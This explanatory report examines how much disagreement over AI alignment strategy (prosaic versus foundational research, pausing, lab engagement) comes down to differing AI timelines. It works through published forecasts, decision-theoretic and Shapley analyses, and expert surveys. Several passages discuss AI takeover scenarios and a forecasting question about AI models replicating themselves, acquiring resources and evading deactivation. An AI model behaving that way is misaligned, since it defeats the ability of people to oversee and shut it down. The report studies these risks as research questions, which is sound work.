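# How Much Disagreement About AI Alignment Strategy Comes Down to Timelines

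## What are timelines, and what are the disputes about strategy?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. The people who work on it or worry about it include academic researchers, campaigners, philanthropic funders and employees of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") systems. Nearly all of them want advanced AI to go well for humanity, but they disagree sharply about which research to do, whether to halt development, and whether to work for an AI company at all. They also disagree about when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world. People often attribute the disagreements about strategy to this disagreement about timing, because someone who expects such AI in two years will want to spend this year differently from someone who expects it in thirty.

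A person's "timeline" is a probability distribution over when a stated event will happen, though in casual talk the word means a single year. If F(t) is the probability the person gives to the event having happened by date t, the median is the date at which F reaches 0.5. The mode is the most likely year, which is the year in which F rises most. An 80% interval runs from the date at which F reaches 0.1 to the date at which it reaches 0.9. F need not ever reach 1, since the event may never happen.

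### Why a single year misleads

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord showed how much uncertainty a single-year forecast leaves out. His main example was a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo forecast when an AI system would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

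The mode and the median differ because the distribution has a long right-hand tail. The event cannot happen in the past, but it can take decades longer than expected, so the probability peaks early and declines slowly. Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential term, assigning 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. On these figures, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of choosing the wrong one.

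Many readers compressed Kokotajlo's best-known work in this way. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, and they took its title for a prediction. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to substantial errors in several newspaper articles, including a Guardian story saying that a leading expert "delays timeline" for humanity's possible destruction.

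Kokotajlo's forecast has moved much earlier since Ord wrote. His group, the AI Futures Project, revises its numbers every few months. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the medians for AI at the level of top experts forward by about a year and a half. The larger change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The distribution Ord reported for Kokotajlo implied a chance between 10% and 27% for the same period.

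A report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, influenced them most. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the group's, had given a less than 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The full title of their post places the intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all", which invites the old misreading.

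### Which event, and how far apart the forecasts are

Ord's own forecast is for a different event from Kokotajlo's. Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. He loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published the largest recent poll among these forecasts, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) about a different milestone from the other forecasts, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Another forecast comes from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who debated Kokotajlo on a podcast that Patel released on 27 November, *AI researchers debate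 what we should do next* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as reported by Ord for Forethought | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The same, with no substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ord, for Forethought | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
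| Erdil, as reported by Patel | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

Under the panel's definition, AGI must be on sale and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. A majority of the panel must also agree that these conditions have been met. A laboratory could therefore be secretly running a very expensive system that met Kokotajlo's definition but not the panel's. Kokotajlo's definition requires more skill, though, because the system must match top experts.

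There is also the condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the event would happen before 2100 at all, and 2050 is the median only if it does. Multiplying through gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the later 2050s. (This treats the panel's middle answers as if they belonged to one person, so it is only a rough guide.)

How much of the gap between 2030 and 2050 do the definitions explain? Some of it, clearly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six things that people may be dating when they talk about timelines:

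- an AI system with some particular capability
- some impact on the physical world
- the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome
- AI taking over AI research, with humans out of the loop
- a visible AI takeover
- the death of everyone

A person could expect years to pass between the first of these events and the last, or could reject the last altogether. Erdil's forecasts depend heavily on which event he is forecasting. His median for full automation is 2040, yet he gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance at more than 50%. Someone who knew only that Erdil says 2040 and Kokotajlo says 2027 would think they disagree much more than they do.

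Definitions don't explain everything, though. The institute polled its panel between 20 April and 11 May, months before the METR report, and some of the panel's short-range forecasts already looked slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The median superforecaster said 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had done better but were still too slow. That seems a good reason to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier, but it's unclear by how much,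 because fast progress on software tasks may not carry over to every office job.

### What a date leaves out

People who agree on when AI will reach roughly human level can still disagree about takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from that level to far beyond it. The usual mechanism for a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI to build more capable AI, and then use that AI to build the next.

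Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of whether AI will soon automate AI research from the question of whether progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He describes this acceleration as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces more capable AI. The loop can stall because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and extra labour may add little to research effort without it. After reading the METR report, Davidson moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation but only moderately towards expecting the acceleration to continue to superintelligence, which he thinks "could still go either way".

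Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a related objection to the AI Futures Project. He says that people with long timelines usually dispute the step from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that is superhuman at everything. They expect the need to collect data in other fields to slow that step, and evidence about Anthropic's research pace doesn't show whether it will. So two forecasters might agree on 2027 for the first milestone and be decades apart on the second. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute isolated the question of takeoff by fixing the date in a pilot survey. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how much progress would accelerate if AI had reached given levels of research skill, such as matching top researchers by 2027.

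Alignment difficulty, the amount and kind of work needed before very capable AI reliably does what its makers intend, is also separate. A person might expect superintelligence in 2028 and think that modest extensions of current methods will keep it well behaved, or expect it in 2060 and think nobody has started on the real problem.

As a first approximation, the chance of an AI catastrophe by some date is the chance that dangerously capable AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it leads to catastrophe if it exists. Suppose two people both give a 50% chance of such AI by 2030, but one puts the chance that it would lead to catastrophe at 10% and the other at 60%. Their timelines are the same, but their overall estimates of catastrophe are 5% and 30%. The two factors are not fully independent, since an earlier date leaves less time to solve alignment, and that is part of why people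 conflate them.

They also mix timelines and strategy in conversation. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that humans will probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years unless the AI companies slow down substantially. That statement combines claims about dates, alignment and policy.

### Four disputes

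The dispute over research is about whether to do prosaic or foundational work. Prosaic alignment research is work on aligning AI built with roughly today's methods. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, named the approach in 2016 and argued for it. Foundational alignment research is the search for a theory of agents, goals and intelligence that would hold however the AI is built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, pursued this approach through the 2010s.

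Pausing means halting the development of more capable frontier AI, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met, while pacing means slowing that development. Lifland and colleagues call for one or the other, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also wants a pause, until alignment and security are in much better shape. Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause.

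Another dispute is over lab engagement, which means trying to reduce risk by working in, funding or cooperating with the firms that build frontier AI. Anthropic is the standard example, since its leaders argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Campaign groups such as PauseAI, which has protested outside AI companies' offices, regard the companies as the source of the danger and press governments to stop them.

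The last dispute is about what kind of technology AI is. Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", powerful in the way electricity was, whose effects will spread through the economy over decades as people and institutions adapt. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the radical view into three claims, which are that recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of the world are each imminent. A sceptic can accept one of these claims and reject the next.

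All four disputes might seem to be about dates. A theory that takes fifteen years to build is no help if AI arrives in three, and a pause seems more urgent the closer the danger is. Patel opened his discussion with Kokotajlo and Erdil by suggesting that "a big crux in this conversation is just timelines". A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. In his written summary, he adds a second crux, how well future AIs would treat humans. This report tests a stronger and more general version of his opening remark: if everyone held the same probability distribution over dates for the same event, most of the disagreement about strategy would disappear.

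## How can we test whether a dispute is about timelines?

We can test whether a dispute is about timelines with a thought experiment called the agreement test. We give two people who disagree about strategy the same probability distribution over dates for the same event, and leave their other beliefs and their values unchanged. If they would now choose the same strategy, they were disagreeing about timelines; if not, they disagree about something else as well. To apply the test, we need to know how dates affect the choice of strategy.

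### How a date affects a choice

In standard decision theory, a person picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When the outcomes depend on when AI arrives, the expected value of an option a is

V(a) = Σₜ P(t) × L(a, t), where L(a, t) = Σₒ Q(o | a, t) × U(o)

P(t) is the probability that AI arrives at date t. Q(o | a, t) is the probability of outcome o if the person chooses option a and AI arrives at t, and U(o) is how much the person values that outcome. L(a, t) is therefore the good that option a would do if AI arrived at t. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this quantity "leverage".

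Two people who both reason this way can choose different strategies because they differ about P, Q or U. A difference in P is a disagreement about timelines. A difference in Q is also a factual disagreement, but about what works, such as whether a research programme would succeed or a treaty would hold. A difference in U is a disagreement about values. Mongin pointed out in *Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle* (2005) that only P, Q and U can justify a choice within this theory, though he grouped P and Q together as probabilities.

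In the dispute over pausing, P(t) has to be the forecast assuming nobody pauses, because a pause is meant to change the arrival date. Any delay then counts as an effect of the pause. Otherwise, a campaigner who expects a pause to work would look like someone with long timelines.

A person's strategy is therefore also poor evidence of their timeline. Someone who gives early arrival only a 20% chance should still plan mainly for it if their work would do more than four times as much good in that case. In his essay for Forethought, Ord thinks a substantial amount of apparent disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. Those who worry about extinction talk about the next few years because so much is at stake if AI comes then, while more conservative people talk about the dates they find most probable. Ord says both groups are right according to his own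 forecast.

Two researchers, called Mia and Will in the appendix to the note on leverage, disagreed even with the date held fixed. Each estimated how good the future would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045 and humanity avoided an AI takeover. Mia's figures were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and Will's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. By their estimates, avoiding a takeover is more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, by 29% for Mia and 54% for Will.

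Suppose someone thinks 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, and could cut the risk of takeover by 1.4 percentage points in the 2027 scenario or by 1 point in the 2035 scenario. On Mia's figures this person should prepare for 2027, and on Will's for 2035, although nobody disagrees about the date. Mia and Will differ most over whether the people in power would have good enough values (57% against 16% in the 2027 scenario). That is partly because Will gives some weight to a stricter idea of what counts as good enough, so it isn't always possible to separate Q from U clearly. They also warn that if they had made their estimates on a different day, they might have found that a different date should take priority.

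### Cara and Dan

In a made-up example of the test, Cara and Dan each have one grant to award and care only about the chance of success. A foundational programme will succeed with probability f if AI arrives late enough for the researchers to finish their theory, and will fail otherwise. A prosaic programme will succeed with probability p regardless of when AI arrives. If s is the probability that AI arrives too early for the theory to be finished, the foundational programme has a (1−s)f chance of succeeding. It is the better choice if (1−s)f > p, which is the same as s < 1 − p/f.

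Cara thinks AI will probably come early (s = 0.7). She gives the foundational programme a 0.3 chance of success if it has time (f = 0.3), and the prosaic programme a 0.15 chance (p = 0.15). For her, the foundational programme's overall chance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so she funds the prosaic one. Dan expects AI later (s = 0.2), is a little more hopeful about the foundational programme (f = 0.4), and has almost no faith in the prosaic one (p = 0.02). For him, the foundational programme's overall chance is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so he funds that one.

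Doctors use a switching point of the same kind. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version, in which a doctor should treat a patient once the probability of disease passes 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%. Two doctors who both think a patient is 30% likely to be ill can still disagree about treatment if one has a threshold of 20% and the other 40%. Cara's threshold is 0.5 and Dan's is 0.95, so they too could disagree even if they gave the same probability.

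The table gives the foundational programme's chance of success minus the prosaic programme's. A positive number means that the person funds the foundational one.

| Probability of early arrival | Cara | Dan | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own (0.7 and 0.2) | −0.06 | 0.30 | No |
| Both 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.30 | Yes, foundational |
| Both 0.7 | −0.06 | 0.10 | No |
| Both 0.97 | −0.14 | −0.01 | Yes, prosaic |

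The dispute ends if Cara adopts Dan's timeline, but continues if Dan adopts Cara's. They agree at any shared value of s below 0.5 or above 0.95, and disagree in between. Meeting halfway, at 0.45, would also end the dispute, though Cara would then favour the foundational programme by only 0.015. So anyone who says that two people "only disagree about timelines" should say which timeline would reconcile them.

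A change in values could also bring them to agree. Suppose Cara came to think that a foundational success would be worth twice as much as a prosaic one, because a general theory would also cover later systems. Foundational work would then score 0.18 for her and prosaic work 0.15, so she would agree with Dan while still expecting AI early.

All of this assumes that Cara and Dan maximise expected value, and some people dispute that approach. *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates* suggests that arguments about AI risk can stem from different approaches to reasoning and decision-making. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, lists choosing a plan that minimises regret over one that maximises impact as a mistake. Minimising regret usually means minimising the largest possible regret. Someone who funds the foundational programme gives up a p chance of success if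 AI comes early, and someone who funds the prosaic one gives up f − p if AI comes late. Neither figure depends on s, so a change of timeline won't alter the choice of someone who minimises their largest regret, as long as they think both early and late arrival are possible.

Agreeing on a timeline can also start a dispute. Mongin's example is a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect an influx of foreign goods and people to sweep away the old way of life. Others love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect only a little extra traffic. Everyone votes for it, but the traditionalists would turn against it if they came to expect the influx. Mongin calls such agreement "spurious unanimity".

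The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose Eve, like Dan, thinks early arrival is unlikely (s = 0.2). But she gives the foundational programme only a 0.1 chance of success even with plenty of time, and the prosaic one 0.15, so she funds prosaic work, as Cara does. If Cara adopts Eve's timeline, Cara switches to foundational work and the two no longer agree on what to fund.

### How much of the gap comes from timelines?

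The agreement test gives only a yes or no at each date, so it doesn't measure how much the difference in timelines contributes to the gap between two people. Foundational minus prosaic is −0.06 for Cara and 0.30 for Dan, a gap of 0.36. We can measure how much timelines contribute to this gap by starting with Cara's beliefs and replacing them with Dan's one at a time.

If s changes first, Cara's figure rises from −0.06 to 0.09, so timelines account for 0.15. If f changes first, lowering s from 0.7 to 0.2 then adds 0.20. The order matters because extra time is worth more to a programme that is more likely to use it well. Lowering s by 0.5 and raising f by 0.1 together add 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 more than the two changes would add separately, and this 0.05 is counted toward whichever change comes second.

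The Shapley method deals with this by averaging each input's contribution over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953, in game theory, to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players, and economists now use it to divide a model's output among its inputs. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) sets out four properties that no other method combines. The contributions add up to the total, and they don't depend on the order in which the inputs change. An input that never affects the result gets nothing. The method is also linear, so doubling the outcome doubles every contribution.

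| Belief that changes | Smallest contribution | Largest contribution | Shapley average | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, the chance of early arrival | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 49% |
| f, the chance that foundational work succeeds given time | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.055 | 15% |
| p, the chance that prosaic work succeeds | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 36% |

In three of the six possible orders s changes before f, and in the other three it changes after, so the average is midway between 0.15 and 0.20. The method therefore splits the extra 0.05 equally between s and f. The order doesn't affect p's contribution, because p is subtracted at the end. Timelines account for about half of the gap between Cara and Dan.

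Percentages like these need care when some differences widen the gap and others narrow it, because some contributions can then be negative, as Audoly and colleagues warn. If Dan were less hopeful about theory than Cara, with f = 0.2, the gap would shrink to 0.20. Timelines would account for 63% of it, p for 65%, and f for minus 28%. Reporting only that timelines explained 63% of that disagreement would be correct but not very helpful.

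The share also doesn't show whether the dispute would end. If both adopt s = 0.7, the remaining gap is 0.16 and they still disagree about what to fund. If both adopt s = 0.2, the gap is larger, at 0.21, but they agree because both figures are now positive.

### One belief can move both the date and the strategy

Real disputes are less tidy than Cara and Dan's numbers, because people's beliefs about timelines are rarely separate from their other beliefs. Dan might not believe that today's methods lead to powerful AI, and therefore both expect AI to come late and think prosaic work is nearly useless.

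Suppose new evidence persuades Dan that they do. His s rises to 0.7 and his p rises to 0.15, so he now compares 0.12 for the foundational programme with 0.15 for the prosaic one, and agrees with Cara. An onlooker would think Dan changed his strategy because his timeline shortened. But suppose instead that he comes to expect early AI because he thinks someone is about to discover a new method. His s again rises to 0.7, but his p stays at 0.02, so he keeps funding foundational work and still disagrees with Cara, even though his timeline has shortened by the same amount.

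The shares can also change when two inputs have a common cause. Audoly and colleagues note that the Shapley method can vary inputs as a group. If Cara's and Dan's beliefs about methods determine both s and p, we can treat the pair as one input, which accounts for 0.305 of the 0.36 gap, about 85%. Timelines then have no separate share, whereas before they had half. Both calculations are correct, and the choice depends on why Cara and Dan expect the dates they do.

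Common causes seem to be widespread in this field. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page that groups disputes by their underlying questions, lists the question of how intelligible intelligence is under timelines, the probability of doom, and the promise of foundational research. Forethought gives another example. If each improvement in AI is harder or slower to make, powerful AI will come later and takeoff will also be slower. Someone who sees no need to hurry because AI is decades away may therefore be relying more on a slow takeoff than on the long timeline.

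We can fix this by specifying why the date moves. For example, a chip shortage could delay AI without changing anyone's mind about which methods will produce it. If Cara would switch to foundational work after hearing about the shortage, the date itself affects her choice.

### The two sides may be dating different events

The test requires one distribution for one event, and a small change in how the event is defined can move the date a long way. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), machine-learning researchers forecast when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey also covered the full automation of labour, which sounds like almost the same thing, but on average the researchers put a 50% chance of that 122 years away, much later than their date for the machines. The two dates can also shift by different amounts. *Thousands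 of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 2022 and 2023 the forecast for such machines came forward by 13 years, to 2047, while the forecast for full automation came forward by 48 years.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks this confusion hides the main disagreement about AI risk. She suspects that many people who aren't especially worried now expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the real world. She proposes imagining that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028, then asking how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year. Some people expect centuries' worth within months of AI becoming vastly superhuman. She thinks many sceptics expect progress to speed up only modestly, or just not to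 slow down.

These people already agree on a date for AGI, so under the agreement test their dispute doesn't look like one about timelines. But they may be many decades apart on when the world will be transformed, and Cotra concludes that the disagreement is still mostly about timelines. It could equally be described as a disagreement about takeoff speed, since she uses timelines to the transformation to measure takeoff. Either description works as long as one states which event the timelines refer to.

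The test should use the event that matters for the decision. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, notes that fully automated AI research could start an intelligence explosion, while AI as adaptable as humans could cause massive job losses. Someone planning for unemployment and someone planning for an intelligence explosion therefore need dates for different events. For Cara and Dan, "early" has to mean before the foundational researchers can finish their theory, and "AI" has to mean a system dangerous enough to need that theory.

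If the event is badly chosen, its forecast date can also reflect beliefs about things other than timing. The classic medical threshold assumes that the probability of disease is independent of how good or bad the outcomes are. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the very event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, because the calculation then counts the clot twice. A forecast of when AI will take over has a similar problem. It already depends on how hard the forecaster thinks alignment is, so giving two people the same takeover date would remove much more than their disagreement about timing.

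### People may choose the timeline that suits their strategy

Sometimes the strategy people prefer also influences which timeline they accept. Ord expects many government ministers, on hearing that experts are deeply uncertain, to pick whichever credible timeline they like best. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption credible.

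People other than ministers might do this too. Someone who has spent ten years on theory has a reason to hope for long timelines, and someone who has just joined an AI company has a reason to believe that the decisive years are now. It is easy to think of a motive for almost any forecast, so the accusation means little without evidence. But where it is true, it undermines the test. If Cara settled on s = 0.7 because it justified work she already wanted to fund, persuading her of a later date wouldn't change her choice. She would probably raise her estimate of the prosaic programme instead.

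Economists have looked for this pattern among themselves. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997), in *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, surveyed 65 labour economists and 69 public-finance economists at leading American universities. They asked for opinions on policies, numerical estimates of the economic quantities relevant to those policies, and values, such as how to trade efficiency against equality. The economists' policy opinions were much more closely related to their values than to their estimates.

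Values and estimates were also correlated with each other more often than chance would explain. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that people's values may influence their estimates, or the reverse. We can't tell which from a correlation alone, and the same is true of a correlation between AI timelines and AI strategies.

As one check, they reversed the order of the policy and estimate questions in a randomly chosen half of the labour questionnaires. If people were adjusting their estimates to fit a policy they had just endorsed, the order should have affected the answers. It made no significant difference except on one question, about raising welfare benefits, where support was lower among economists who had given their estimates first. This is evidence against adjustment on the spot, but not against a bias people already had before the survey. A survey about AI could easily do the same by asking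 half of its respondents for their dates first and the other half for their strategies first.

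## What have studies of AI risk disagreement found?

Cara and Dan are invented, and nobody seems to have put real people who disagree about AI strategy through the full agreement test. Researchers have mostly studied a related disagreement about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. This is the main limit of the evidence, because people's risk estimates only partly determine what they think should be done. Still, one group of researchers asked both sides to suppose that a particular event happens by a particular date, which is much of what the test requires.

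### Does more discussion bring the two sides together?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, which suggests that they didn't disagree simply because they hadn't heard each other's best arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, but the two groups often agreed about near-term AI developments.

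Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, wasn't enough to absorb them. The institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). A later version of the paper appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

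Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs every two weeks for video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's views.

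The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion accounted for little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release.

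By the end of the study, each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did. So ignorance of the arguments is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, although someone can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the gap between the two sides lasted, but its size is not a finding, because they chose people who disagreed strongly.

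Scientists who try adversarial collaboration on other subjects don't often convert each other either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Which events would change people's minds?

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the team turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the question's "value of information", which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate of the risk. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in question,

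VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), with logarithms to base 10. D measures how far an estimate moves when it goes from p to q. It gives changes near zero more weight than a simple difference in percentage points would, which is useful when half the participants start at around 0.1%.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate of catastrophe rises to 28% if that happens and falls to 15.7% if it doesn't, which gives the question a value of information of 0.0045. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 on the same scale, so the question is worth about 2% as much as the oracle. That was typical of the concerned group's best questions. When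 the researchers instead chose the best question for each individual, it was worth 5.3% as much as the oracle to the median concerned participant and 9.5% as much to the median sceptic.

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer, so they also calculated how much each answer would narrow the gap between each sceptic and each concerned participant. The question that would narrow it most was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild.

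In one pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael, Blake was a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, while Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR reported these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. Both thought the report unlikely, so the narrower gap counts for more in the expected gap, which Rosenberg and colleagues put at 21.48 points. (A plain weighted average gives about 21.7, but they measured the reduction on a logarithmic scale and then converted it into points.) The best question they found would therefore close only about 5% of the gap, mostly by lowering Yael's estimate rather than raising Blake's.

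The estimates that assume an event has happened are more relevant to timelines than the 5% figure, because both groups assume the same event by the same date. The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100.

| What participants supposed | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (their initial estimates) | 25% | 0.10% |
| By 2030, AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 30% | 0.21% |
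| By 2030, the computing power needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 32% | 0.30% |
| By 2030, METR reports the abilities described above | 25% | 1% |
| By 2070, the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 26% | 0.50% |

If the sceptics were calm mainly because they thought such AI was far off, supposing that it comes by 2030 should have alarmed them. That assumption doubled or tripled their median risk estimate in two cases and multiplied it by ten in another, but left them far below the concerned group. Their low starting estimates left room for a larger increase. The median sceptic gave a 2% chance that AI would be writing and deploying AI by 2030. Someone with that estimate and a 0.1% overall risk estimate could consistently put the risk at up to 5% if this happened, but the median answer was 0.21%.

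This isn't quite the agreement test, since none of these events is the arrival of AI powerful enough to cause the catastrophe. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on most questions. When asked to suppose that AI writes AI, a sceptic may imagine a harmless version and a concerned participant an alarming one.

The question about rapid economic growth is the closest to a question about transformative AI. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance of such growth by 2070, the sceptics' median was 2%, and every sceptic's forecast was below the lowest in the concerned group. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that an economy growing that fast must contain dangerously powerful AI, and others that people must have learned to control it. Rosenberg and colleagues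 expected that learning the answer would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 5%.

Of the questions that would have an answer by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. Most sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to give at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI. Rosenberg and colleagues think the influence of peers probably reflects an expectation that trusted peers change their minds only for good reasons, rather than a desire to conform.

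The agreement test is harder to interpret if people take their timelines and their views about strategy from the same trusted group, because the two will then go together even if neither depends on the other. If an outsider persuaded someone in that position to accept a different timeline, they might still keep the strategy their group recommends.

### Two dates, four centuries apart

The two groups hardly differed on whether people would develop "powerful AI" by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

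They also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

The groups' similar forecasts of powerful AI by 2100 don't show that they had similar timelines, because someone with a median of 2035 and someone with a median of 2080 could both give a 90% chance by then. Their forecasts of economic growth suggest that their timelines differed. But because both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, differences in when it arrives can't account for most of a gap of four centuries.

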